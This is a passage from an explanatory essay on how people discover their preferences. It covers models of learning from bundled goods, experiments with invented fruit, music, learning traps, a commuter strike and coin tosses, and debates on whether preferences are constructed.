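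One plate of plain celeriac makes the smaller eigenvalue positive, but further mash hardly increases it, and it never exceeds 0.5. If she lived forever, one such plate a year would be enough, because the eigenvalue would keep growing. She would stop learning again if the canteen dropped celeriac from the menu or went back to serving it only in the same mash.

The second part of the proposition limits how fast she can learn. With k goods and t meals, the expected squared errors in her estimates add up to at least σ²k²/t. She reaches this minimum if she eats one good per meal and eats each good equally often. For two goods and 100 meals, the minimum is 0.04σ².

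This makes mixing look worse than it is, because Della Lena and colleagues fix the size of each meal by requiring the squares of the amounts to add up to 1. Alice can have a full portion of one food or 0.71 portions each of two foods. If she can have full portions of both, combinations may teach her more.

Statisticians know this from a puzzle about how to weigh several objects on an inaccurate scale. Suppose Alice wants to estimate how much she enjoys rice, lentils, and spinach. If she eats each one alone, the variance of each estimate is σ². Suppose instead that she eats rice with lentils, rice with spinach, and lentils with spinach. To estimate her enjoyment of rice, she can add her enjoyment of the two meals with rice, subtract her enjoyment of the third, and halve the result. This estimate also takes three meals, but its variance is 0.75σ².

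The advantage grows with the number of objects. Mood (1946), in *On Hotelling's Weighing Problem*, found that when *p* objects share *N* weighings on a one-pan scale, the variance of each estimate can be of the order of 4σ²/*N*. Weighing them one at a time gives *p*σ²/*N*, about 25 times as much for 100 objects. So mixed experiences need not slow learning if the mixtures vary in the right way and the learner can do the arithmetic.

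### When someone else designs the mixture

Alice may have little control over which things she experiences together. A canteen decides what goes on the plate, a software company decides which programs to bundle, and a streaming service decides what to show on the first screen. Della Lena and colleagues ask how such a provider can speed up or slow down a consumer's learning.

A provider that knows Alice's past meals can still do this even if it knows nothing about her tastes. For the earlier line of four foods, the table compares how much different next meals of equal size, in the sense above, would reduce the total expected squared error in her estimates.

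| Next meal | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All four foods, mostly lentils and spinach | 2% |
| Rice and lentils, which she has had together | 4% |
| Rice alone | 13% |
| Rice and spinach, which she has never had together | 15% |
| More lentils and yoghurt, less rice and spinach | 23% |

Della Lena and colleagues call the first meal a popularity-biased bundle. It gives the most weight to the foods that dominate her past combinations, so it mainly repeats what she knows. Even if she ate it forever, about 90% of her initial expected error would remain. The last meal is the correlation-breaking bundle, which varies the foods in the direction she knows least about. Its best composition changes as she learns, so the provider has to recalculate it after each meal.

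The correlation-breaking bundle contains negative amounts of rice and spinach, which can't be served, but it makes sense as a change to a familiar dish. The provider removes half a portion of rice and spinach and adds half a portion of lentils and yoghurt. Similarly, a phone can have a better camera and a smaller battery than the standard model. A recommender system can only add items, but it could approximate this kind of change by favouring items that the user has rarely had together with others, much as rice with spinach does in the table.

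Della Lena and colleagues compare popularity-biased bundles to Netflix's Top 10 and Amazon's bestseller lists, and correlation-breaking bundles to Spotify's Discover Weekly. The comparison needs some care because "popular" in their mathematics means what this consumer has often had together, whereas a bestseller list reflects what other people buy. A bestseller could be entirely new to Alice and teach her a lot. The two meanings match only if we treat the whole audience as one representative consumer, as Della Lena and colleagues sometimes do.

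A provider that knows both Alice's true preferences and her estimates can target particular errors. Whether it gains by correcting them depends on its costs. Suppose the canteen can charge her whatever she believes a portion is worth. Potato costs 1 to serve and is worth 1 to her, but she believes it is worth 3, so the canteen makes 2 per portion and she loses 2. If celeriac costs 2 to serve, the canteen would make 3 per portion once she knew it was worth 5, so it gains by helping her find out. If celeriac costs 3.5, the canteen would make only 1.5, so it does better by serving mixtures that keep her overestimating potato. Selling potato creates no net benefit for the two of them combined, while selling celeriac would create 1.5 even at this higher cost.

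Proposition 6 generalises this example to a provider that gives enough weight to future profits and faces a consumer whose experiences contain little noise. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows may have slowed users' learning about the browser, since they judged the two together. Microsoft Office may have had the opposite effect, because people who bought it for Word also got Excel and could find out that they liked it. The paper does not test these interpretations. In *The learning effects of subsidies to bundled goods*, Alvarez (2023) uses a model and an experiment to study whether temporary subsidies for a bundle can change later demand by helping buyers learn about one of its parts.

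A real platform would struggle to target an individual user's errors. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) points out that the platform may see only whether users accept a recommendation, not how much they enjoyed it. Della Lena and colleagues reply that a firm can use surveys and market experiments to learn about the average consumer. It could then exploit errors that many people share, but not those specific to Alice. A system that keeps recommending the same combinations also slows learning even if its designers didn't intend it to.

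### Actors as ingredients

Della Lena and colleagues show the arithmetic on real data by treating films as bundles and actors as goods. They use box-office takings, adjusted for ticket prices, as a proxy for the enjoyment of a single representative viewer. The data cover 680 films released between 1964 and 2020 and 121 actors who each appear in at least six films with known takings. An actor's estimated value is the extra money a film seems to earn because that actor is in it.

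When *Thor: Ragnarok* came out in 2017, the estimate for Cate Blanchett, who appears in it, changed sharply. The estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and the one for Samuel L. Jackson rose, although none of these three is in the film. Chains of shared films connect them to Blanchett, just as shared meals connect yoghurt to rice.

Some actors are almost as hard to separate as the vegetables in the mash. William Shatner and Leonard Nimoy nearly always appear together, in *Star Trek* films, so the data contain very little information about how they differ. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films in the data, so no calculation could separate their contributions.

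The exercise shows what least squares does with overlapping casts, but not that filmgoers reason this way. Della Lena and colleagues say they do not intend it as evidence for the model. Takings also depend on marketing and the popularity of a series, and the estimates cannot be checked because nobody knows the true values. The calculation lowered DiCaprio's estimate, and would have done so even if no viewer liked him any less.

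### When the parts do not simply add up

The model assumes that the value of a meal is the sum of the values of its parts. If Alice likes celeriac much better with potato than without, eating it plain will mislead her about how much she would like a mash of the two. Della Lena and colleagues can handle this by treating each combination as an additional good with its own value. In the film data, the estimate for DiCaprio himself can be positive while the extra terms for his pairings with Blanchett and Mark Wahlberg are negative. But Alice can then no longer learn everything by trying each food alone, because she can learn the value of a combination only by having it. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from six with four foods to 190 with twenty.

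Addition also fails when the total has a ceiling. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* describes a task in which people look at an imaginary patient's meals and learn which foods cause an allergic reaction. If they already know that bananas cause it, and the patient reacts after eating bananas and mushrooms together, they tend not to learn that mushrooms cause it too. Because the reaction either happens or doesn't, they can't tell from it whether there were two causes. Enjoyment may have a similar ceiling. If good company already makes lunch about as pleasant as it can be, Alice will not notice what the food adds.

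Company can distort her estimates by any amount. Suppose it makes the baseline α 2 units higher than she thinks. If she eats one portion of one food at each lunch, she will credit the food with the extra enjoyment and overrate every food by 2, however long she continues. She could try to estimate the baseline too, but not from these lunches alone, because the baseline always comes with exactly one portion of food. She would learn which food she likes best, but to learn how much she likes each one, she has to vary how much she eats.

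The model also assumes fixed tastes, and its consumer gives every past meal equal weight. If Alice's enjoyment of potato fell from 3 to 1 after 100 plain servings, her estimate would still be 2 after another 100. Gershman's version allows values to drift, so the learner becomes less certain over time and responds more strongly to new experience.

The most important simplification is that the consumer does not choose what to sample. She accepts whatever the provider offers if it is priced at or below what she thinks it is worth. A consumer who chose for herself might do worse if she left some goods untried. The greedy agent in *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) similarly never uses one of its two controls, because it starts out believing that the control has no effect.

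She might also do much better by separating the parts on purpose. The user in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) adds a bonus to options she is unsure about, as the UCB1 algorithm does. Alice has a good reason to do the same if she realises she does not know how much each vegetable adds to the value of the mash. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that celeriac is worth 5 and potato 1, or the other way round. Two portions of plain celeriac are then worth 6 to her on average, the same as the mash, so at equal prices she gives up nothing by trying them. Afterwards she will know which vegetable to order, and every lunch will be worth 10. Even if a plate of a single vegetable were always 1 unit less enjoyable, she would still try one if her discount factor were above a quarter.

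She would therefore eat mash for thirty years only if she was myopic, if she felt sure of a wrong division, or if the canteen never served the vegetables separately. The last of these is easy to fix in a canteen but much harder in a job, where the work, the colleagues and the salary come together. Somebody who has enjoyed the same job for twenty years may have no idea how much of the enjoyment came from the work. To find out, they would have to do the same work somewhere else.

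## What experiments with people show

The models show how an agent can stop learning too early, but not how often people do. Measuring this directly would require knowing how much someone would enjoy a food they have never eaten. In an online experiment published in 2020, Delaney and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the foods and the tastes.

### A game with invented fruit

The experiment turns their model into a game. In each round, the player has a budget to spend in a shop that always sells bread, worth 65 points a unit. The shop also sells a changing selection from ten fictional fruits. Five of them have a 50% chance of being available in any round, and the other five have a 25% chance. Fruit costs the same as bread. Each fruit has a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, which the software picks at random for each player.

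At first, players see only a guess of each fruit's value, which is the true value plus or minus a random error. When they buy one whole unit of a fruit, the software replaces the guess with the true value. Players earned a dollar for every 1,000 points and made $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for answering a questionnaire.

Delaney and colleagues varied the length of the game (10 or 20 rounds), the budget per round (3 or 6 units), and the largest possible error in a starting guess (25 or 49 points) between players. They recruited players in February 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the people who signed up, 646 finished the game and 606 did not. Of those 606, 547 never made a choice, probably because of server problems, so they are unlikely to have dropped out because the game was going badly.

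Assigned values let Delaney and colleagues compare each player's beliefs with the truth. Real fruit would have made the results much harder to interpret. Some players would have known mangoes since childhood, some would have had enough after the second one, and some would have liked them only with yoghurt. Most importantly, if a player never tried the kumquats, nobody could have said whether this was a mistake.

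### What the players discovered

| By the last round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Had tried every fruit truly better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Had tried every fruit that looked better than bread | 59.4% | 89.3% |
| Had done so, but still missed a fruit truly better than bread | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Average error in beliefs about value | −2.9 points | −2.0 points |
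| Points earned in that round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

In the longer game, about two in five players never found all the fruits they would have preferred to bread. Scarcity explains little of this, since the shop had offered the average player 98.5% of the goods by the last round.

Learning slowed well before the end. In the longer game, players learned roughly one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only about one every twelve rounds in rounds 15 to 18. Three quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Choices that contradicted earlier ones also became less common after the fifth round, as the theory predicts.

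The players became pessimistic too. Their errors averaged almost zero at the start, because the software was as likely to overstate a fruit's value as to understate it. By the end of the longer game, they undervalued untried fruits by an average of 15 points. The average error over all fruits is much closer to zero because it includes the ones whose values they knew.

Delaney and colleagues also estimated how each condition affected the chance that a player had tried a particular fruit by a given round, with the other conditions held equal. Players were about 11 percentage points more likely to have tried a common fruit than a rare one. The larger budget raised the chance by 6.5 percentage points, and the longer game raised it by 14.5. If the starting guess was 10 points higher, the chance rose by about 7 percentage points in the low-noise version. The chance fell by about 6 percentage points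 if the other goods were worth 10 points more on average. All of these effects are in the direction the model predicts.

Raising the largest error in the guesses from 25 to 49 made players about 15 percentage points more likely to have tried a fruit with the lowest possible guess, because a very low guess is less discouraging when it might be badly wrong. It also made them about 15 points less likely to have tried a fruit with the highest possible guess.

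One result does not fit far-sighted learning. In a direct comparison, players with 20 rounds tried fewer new fruits in the first round than players with 10 rounds. They had more time to use what they learned, so they should have explored more from the start. They had overtaken the 10-round players by round 10, but Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for the slow start.

### How many players were really stuck

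The finding that about a third of players were stuck assumes that they took the starting guesses at face value and did not look ahead, so they would not try any fruit with a guess below 65. Delaney and colleagues also calculated how many would be stuck if they were willing to try any fruit that could possibly be worth trying, and found that the share fell to about 12% in each game.

Delaney and colleagues think that the players were closer to the first description, because most of them had stopped trying new fruits by the end. But even a far-sighted player should stop near the end of a game, and other results suggest that many players were more adventurous. A myopic player who trusted the guesses would try at most the fruits with guesses above 65, about half of them. By the end of the longer game, the players had tried about 87% of the fruits, and half of the players had tried every one.

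Some of this was probably deliberate experimentation. Players bought the basket that looked best in only about 42% of first rounds, but in 69% of last rounds in the longer game. They also bought other baskets more often when they had more rounds left or a larger budget.

Some of it may have been sensible scepticism about the guesses. Suppose the largest error is 25 and a fruit has a starting guess of 55. The guess alone allows a true value from 30 to 80, but no fruit is worth less than 50. A player who knows this should expect about 65, the same as from bread. With errors of up to 49, the player should expect about 65 even when the guess is only 31. The calculation that gives 12% assumes that players know the range of values, so it differs from the first calculation in that assumption as well as in patience.

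### What the missing fruit cost

In the last round of the longer game, players earned 95.4% of what they could have earned with full knowledge of their assigned tastes. Undiscovered preferences explain only part of the shortfall. Over the whole experiment, 21% of the time, players chose a fruit they had already tried even though a good they knew to be better was available. Neither caution nor curiosity can explain these choices, so they were probably slips. Most were small, and in about 64% of them the better good was worth less than 10 points more.

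In 554 of the 9,450 rounds, players earned nothing. Even the worst fruit was worth 50 points, so they had probably let the one-minute time limit run out. These rounds account for about half of what players lost over the whole game compared with perfect play.

The percentages also overstate how well players did, because someone who bought only bread would have earned about 89% of the maximum on average. Over all their rounds, players earned 89.6% in the longer game and 84.6% in the shorter one, so buying only bread would have served them about as well or better. Exploring helped only later. By the last round of the longer game, the average player had closed somewhat more than half of the gap between buying only bread and choosing perfectly.

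Twenty rounds are also too few to show that any player had stopped learning for good. At least 35% of the players in the longer game still had an untried fruit and tried nothing new in the last three rounds, but some of them might have tried it by round 50. The result that learning can stop for good comes from the theory. The experiment shows that people slow down in the way the theory describes, and that the fruits they leave untried are mostly ones they underrate.

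The players also had no tastes to discover. They did not have to notice how much they enjoyed something, remember it or work out its cause, because the software displayed this information as a number. This made learning easier than it is in life, but the game also lacked some of the things that lead people to try new food, such as smell, boredom and the food on a friend's plate.

### An experiment with real enjoyment

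Later work used music instead of the invented fruits. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people, mostly university students, to choose one of four musical styles 50 times. After each choice, participants listened to a one-minute sample from that style and rated it out of ten. Of the participants, 68 chose among familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers gave each participant a recording of ten tracks, selected partly by how highly that participant had rated them.

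An earlier experiment by Armantier and co-authors (2016) also studied how people discover their preferences. According to Delaney and colleagues, it compared theories of how people update their beliefs and did not test whether they stop exploring too soon. The music study provides a little evidence about stopping, because it records both what people chose and how much they enjoyed it.

Participants explored most in the first 12 rounds or so. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues measured how concentrated each person's choices were, using an index that runs from 0.25 (choices divided equally among the four styles) to 1 (always the same style). With familiar music, the average rose from 0.42 in the first 12 rounds to 0.54 in the next 13, then stayed about the same. With unfamiliar music, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.37.

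So people's choices settled early, but perhaps without matching what they liked. Among the familiar styles, classical music and jazz together got 26% of choices, against 40% for pop and rock and 34% for rap and R&B. But the estimated average liking for classical and jazz was 5.2 out of 10, close to the 5.4 for pop and rock and above that for rap and R&B. People had apparently underrated classical and jazz, the familiar styles they chose least. They were right to avoid traditional Asian music, which they enjoyed least.

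The evidence for underrating is suggestive at best. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues inferred how much participants expected to enjoy each style from how often they said they listened to it, rather than asking them to predict their enjoyment. But someone who expects to enjoy jazz may seldom listen to it because their friends dislike it. Participants also rated only the music they chose, so those who avoided jazz supplied few ratings of it. This may have made jazz look better liked than it would have if everyone had rated it.

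The participants were far from myopic, or at least far from consistent. The researchers estimate that they passed over the style they could expect to enjoy most in 45% of rounds with familiar music and 62% with unfamiliar music. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, explored several times as much as others. An agent who tries something else this often is less likely to stay wrong about its preferences forever than Ben, who buys bread every time.

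Not all of this variety was for the sake of learning. People tire of hearing the same style, and those who explored a lot among familiar styles enjoyed themselves more overall partly because they avoided this boredom. With unfamiliar music, exploring brought no overall benefit, because people who chose at random heard more of what they disliked. The music was also free, and a bad choice lasted only a minute. People might explore much less when a trial uses up a week's holiday.

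### Avoiding more than necessary

People can also get stuck by drawing too broad a conclusion from a bad experience. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied what they call learning traps, which are false beliefs that persist even after long experience. In their task, participants repeatedly decided whether to open a package. Opening a blue square package lost them a point, and opening any other package earned them one. Leaving a package closed earned nothing.

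Suppose half of the packages are blue and half are red, and half of each colour are square and half are round. Someone who understands the rule leaves only the blue squares closed and earns an average of 0.75 points per package. Someone who has opened a few blue squares may instead conclude that all blue packages are bad. They then leave every blue package closed and earn an average of 0.5 points, no more than if they opened everything. They will not correct the mistake, because only a round blue package could show them that some blue packages are good, and they no longer open those.

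Rich and Gureckis found that people reliably fell into this trap, even when the researchers changed the task in ways they expected to help. Participants who saw inside only the packages they opened tended to rely on a single feature. Those who also saw inside the packages they left closed tended to use both features. So people could learn the full rule, but usually not from the results of their own choices alone.

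Every blue square is bad and every round blue package is good, so luck plays no part here, unlike in the case of the bad fish. People go wrong by paying attention to one feature and then avoiding everything that shares it, much as Alice gave up on bananas after a disappointing plantain.

Earning points differs from tasting food, and people may generalise more carefully about food than about coloured packages. But they have to generalise somehow, since no two meals are exactly alike.

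### When a strike closes the usual route

If people leave good options untried, some of them should change their habits after being forced to try something else. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tested this in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, using a strike on the London Underground that closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time on 5 and 6 February 2014. The strike forced commuters to try other routes, much as Alice had to try something else when the canteen ran out of tomato soup.

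The researchers used electronic travel card data to follow 18,113 people who travelled every weekday morning, and compared those who left their usual route during the strike with those who kept to it. Afterwards, the first group's chance of making their old journey on a given morning fell by 5.7 percentage points more than the second group's. The pattern was similar among people who had made exactly the same journey on every working day before the strike. A week after the stations reopened, the share who travelled by a different route was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during the strike.

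These commuters could have tried the other route on any earlier morning. They kept using it when the old one was available again, which suggests that they preferred it. The group that had changed route also cut an average of about 20 seconds from trips of about 32 minutes. If the whole saving came from the 5% or so who switched, they each saved about six minutes per trip.

Larcom and colleagues then asked whether the commuters had been right not to experiment. They valued the average saving, 40 seconds a day for four years, at about £380. A commuter who weighed costs and benefits correctly would have passed up the experiment only if one trial trip cost more than that. They find such a high cost implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. The version they published in 2017 also concludes that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

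This comparison is imperfect because people partly chose whether to leave their usual route, and those who did may have been more flexible to begin with. A stricter comparison groups commuters only by whether the strike closed a station where they normally started or finished. The difference in switching is then 2.6 points instead of 5.4, and the time saving is about half as large. This probably understates the effect, since some people in the unaffected group had to change route because a connecting station closed. Even so, half of £380 is large compared with the loss from one slow morning.

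The strike is better evidence that commuters experimented too little than that they had undiscovered tastes. They seem to have been wrong mainly about distances and line speeds, which they could have looked up. They switched more where the Underground map, which is not drawn to scale, distorts distances most, and there is some evidence that they switched more if their usual line was slow. Tastes may have mattered too, because a new route can turn out to be quieter or include a pleasant walk, but the travel cards do not record this.

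Most commuters did not switch. Some were probably already on their best route. Others may have tried a bad alternative on a crowded day and missed a better one, so we cannot tell from the strike how many people were still making a mistake.

### When a coin decides

Levitt's coin-toss study looked at more important decisions than a route to work. It found that people who were undecided about a major change were happier six months later if they had made it, but its estimates are much less certain than this headline finding suggests.

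Six months after the coin toss, people whose coin had favoured an important change were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made it, and about a quarter of a point happier on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only through the decision, as Levitt assumes, the whole difference comes from the 11% whose decision the coin changed, so they gained about nine times as much on average, or 2.2 points.

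This calculation also multiplies any other effect of the coin by nine. If people were slightly disappointed when the coin came up "stay" and rated their happiness a tenth of a point lower as a result, the estimated benefit of change would rise by 0.9 points. The estimated benefit of quitting a job is 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3. People rated their happiness at about 7 on average, so a true gain of 5 points is hard to believe.

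Two months after the toss, the estimated benefit for important decisions was 0.6 points, which is not clearly different from zero. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, Levitt found no clear effect on happiness at either point. This could be because people can easily find out how they feel about dyed hair, or because hair has little to do with happiness.

Levitt received only 8,159 replies after six months from more than 22,000 tosses. To check for bias, he surveyed friends or relatives whom some participants had named. Judging by their reports, 86% of people who obeyed the coin replied to the two-month survey, compared with 80% of people who ignored the coin. This difference exaggerates the coin's influence on behaviour. But he found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if their coin had favoured change, which would have been more damaging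 to the conclusion about happiness.

Even if changes do make such people happier, they may not have discovered a new preference. Someone who leaves a partner may have known for years that they would be better off alone, but put off leaving because they dreaded the conversation. Someone who goes back to college and finds that they love it is a better example of discovering a preference. For the question about going back to college, the estimated effect after six months was almost exactly zero, but with a standard error of 1.3, the true effect could be large in either direction.

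### Predicting enjoyment without trying

Delaney and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell (1990), who observed that people predict familiar and immediate experiences fairly well. But they also cite a 2005 review by Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, which found systematic errors in people's forecasts of their own happiness, and George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler (1995), who found that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes.

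These findings would make sense if people predict what they will like mainly from memory. Alice has no memories from which to predict how much she would like celeriac, or how she will feel about tomato soup after a year of eating it. On this account, people predict worst in exactly the cases where they could have an undiscovered preference.

The music study suggests that some familiarity with a thing may not be enough for people to learn how much they like it. The students had surely heard classical music before, but on average they seem to have liked it more than one would expect from their listening habits. They may have judged the whole style by a few pieces they remembered, or never given classical music much attention.

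Thinking harder about a choice does not seem to replace experience either. Delaney and colleagues describe a study by Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006), in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. At first, many of their choices broke the rules of expected utility theory. Repetition reduced the number of violations only when participants saw the outcome of each gamble. This supports Plott's view that feedback helps people choose consistently, but it does not show that they came to choose what they truly liked.

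Bad predictions may do little harm if options are easy to try. In the fruit game, nearly doubling the largest error in the starting guesses reduced average earnings only from 87.6% to 86.3% of the maximum. Players relied on a guess only until they bought the fruit, and they gave up a few points to try it. A student choosing a career may guess just as poorly, but could need years of training to learn the career's true value to them.

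## Whether there are fixed preferences to discover

Alice can be wrong about celeriac soup only if it has a fixed value to her. In the models, the soup is worth 9 to her before she tastes it and stays worth 9 however anyone asks her about it. Many psychologists doubt that people have such fixed values. If they are right, Alice's loyalty to tomato soup may not be a mistake.

### Preferences that people make up when asked

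In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. An agent in a model of preference discovery is like the first umpire, because it reports on something real and may be wrong. Slovic thinks that people facing complex or unfamiliar options are more like the third, in that their answers create the preferences they report.

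His main evidence comes from preference reversals. In an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. One gave them an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

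Slovic argues that the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. People who have to name a price start from the amount they could win, 79 chips, and don't lower it enough. People who have to choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, ran experiments meant to discredit the finding. They checked thirteen possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals remained.

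Reversals also occur outside gambling. In one study that Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. He concludes that people do not read their preferences off a "master list". In a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones.

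These findings are a serious problem for measuring preferences by asking people, but less of a problem for the idea that Alice would enjoy one soup more than another. Pricing a gamble is hard, and people can get it wrong in different ways even when they are sure how much they like money. In the terms of the models, the reversals show that the question affects what people report, but they don't show that it affects what people would experience.

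### A noise without a settled price

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) describes a more direct challenge, an experiment in which people knew exactly what they were pricing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nearly all of them students. They asked some participants whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no amount to the rest.

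Each participant then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, with three rounds of each. After each answer, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the participant's price, they heard the sound and received the computer's price. Naming more or less than the lowest payment they would really accept could therefore only leave them worse off.

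| Amount mentioned at the start | Average price asked | Sounds heard, out of 9 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 40 cents | 4.5 | $2.16 |
| None | 44 cents | 4.1 | $2.06 |
| 50 cents | 60 cents | 2.8 | $1.53 |

Within each group, prices rose sensibly with duration. Participants asked for an average of 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. But the groups started from different prices, and the gap between them did not close over the nine trials. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people start with only a rough range of acceptable prices, settle on a figure within it when they have to answer, and then keep their later answers consistent with the first.

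This gives an observer another reason to distrust consistent choices, since Alice may order the same thing each time only because she remembers what she ordered last time.

People's rankings of the sound were more stable than their prices. In a follow-up with 90 students, Ariely and colleagues used digits from each student's social security number as the starting amount. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, against $3.55 for the others. But the number had no detectable effect on where they ranked the sound among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The students seem to have known roughly how bad the sound was, but not how much money to ask for in return for hearing it.

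Comparisons between experiences can shift too. In another of their experiments, people chose between the sound and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. On average, those who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. If that happened to Alice, she wouldn't learn her taste from a trial, however large the portion.

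### Discovering a taste, acquiring one and forming a habit

Alice might also have a real but newly acquired taste for celeriac soup. Suppose her employer pays her to eat the soup every day for three months, and she keeps ordering it after the payments stop. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Alice may have discovered a taste, in which case she would have enjoyed the soup at any time. She may instead have acquired the taste. People often come to like things because they are familiar, and they stop noticing a bitter flavour or a strong smell. They can also learn to enjoy a taste because something pleasant follows it, as caffeine follows the bitterness of coffee. Or Alice may have formed a habit, and the soup may taste no better to her than it did on the first day. Psychologists use the word "habit" for behaviour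 that a familiar situation sets off automatically, and economists use it for behaviour that past repetition has made easier or more rewarding.

Her orders look the same in all three cases. An observer could learn more by asking her to predict how much she will enjoy each bowl, having her rate it afterwards, and then moving the soup to a different counter.

| What happened | Her ratings | Her predictions | After the soup moves |
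|---|---|---|---|
| She discovered a taste | High from the first bowl | Rise soon after the first bowl | She looks for it |
| She acquired a taste | Rise over weeks | Rise over weeks | She looks for it |
| She formed a habit | May not change | May not change | She may stop ordering it |

Chapman and Gneezy mention a similar sign of habit, that the behaviour continues when the reason for it has gone. Someone who always cycles home after class may set off for home even when they have dinner plans elsewhere. They also propose testing whether a person enjoys an activity or only wants its results by asking whether the person would press a magic button that delivered the results without the activity. Someone who drinks coffee for the taste rather than the caffeine should be happy with a good decaffeinated cup when nobody is watching.

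The tests can be inconclusive. Ratings may rise because Alice has started using the scale differently, or because the first few bowls were bad. Skiing is even harder to classify, because beginners are often frightened and enjoy it only once they can do it well. Chapman and Gneezy count this as discovery because, in their view, the skill lets the skier find a preference that already existed. That is reasonable if the preference is for skiing well, but not if it is for going down a slope on skis, because the beginner really did dislike that.

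As with the olives, whether Alice was mistaken when she refused the soup depends on whether she later discovered a taste for it or acquired one. If she acquired it, she was right that she wouldn't enjoy the first bowl, though she may have been wrong about the fiftieth. A helper who pays her to eat soup may then be creating the taste they claim to have discovered.

The London Underground strike is easier to interpret than a three-month payment. It lasted two days, which is very little time to acquire a taste or form a habit, so the commuters who kept their new routes had probably discovered that those routes suited them better.

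### How much practice repairs

Defenders of fixed preferences reply that many anomalies are beginners' mistakes. Their best evidence is the gambling study by van de Kuilen and Wakker, in which people who saw the outcomes of their gambles improved with repetition. Each participant faced fifteen pairs of related choices. For illustration, suppose you choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $40, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory requires you to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

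In Van de Kuilen and Wakker's (2006) data, 12 of the 26 people with feedback broke this rule in the first pair and 6 in the last. Without feedback, the number fell only from 18 to 16 out of 26. The improvement with feedback came entirely from more people taking the riskier option twice. Their number rose from 7 to 13, while the number who took the safer option twice stayed at 7. Feedback may have helped people find out how much risk they liked, but it may also have taught them that the riskier gambles usually paid better.

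Other studies are less encouraging. In *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* (2015), Nicholls, Romm and Zimper had 63 students bet on balls from an urn without telling them the mix of colours. The students who saw each ball learned the mix fairly well, but they broke a related rule of consistency as often at the end as at the start. Those who did not see the balls improved slightly. *Does Learning Diminish Violations of Independence, Coalescing and Monotonicity?* (2006) reports that a chance to learn about the probabilities increased consistent choices in some cases but also increased systematic violations. Sugden recalls that he and his co-workers often found that violations persisted after repeated practice with real money at stake.

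People may become more consistent with practice without discovering a preference they already had. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) had 308 people choose from the same fifteen menus of lotteries five times without telling them any results. The share whose choices fitted a single strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, and the average decision time fell from about 21 seconds to 8. Dohmen and Gerasimou say that participants may have been discovering their preferences or constructing them. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people in those markets could have learned to avoid the penalties without learning anything about their tastes.

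Practice with feedback shows that some inconsistencies are errors, which is evidence against the view that people construct all their preferences. But practice doesn't explain the noise experiment, where people heard the sound repeatedly and kept to their arbitrary prices. It also can't help with an option that a person never tries.

### How fixed tastes can look unstable

Della Lena and colleagues offer a different defence. Someone with fixed tastes who can't tell which part of a mixed experience she enjoyed may change her valuations in ways that look arbitrary. In the earlier example, Alice enjoyed some plain rice more than she expected and lowered her estimate for yoghurt, which she had not eaten that day. An observer who asked her to price yoghurt before and after lunch could easily conclude that she was making up her prices on the spot. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that the "context"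 that seems to alter people's preferences may sometimes be the combination of things they have experienced at the same time.

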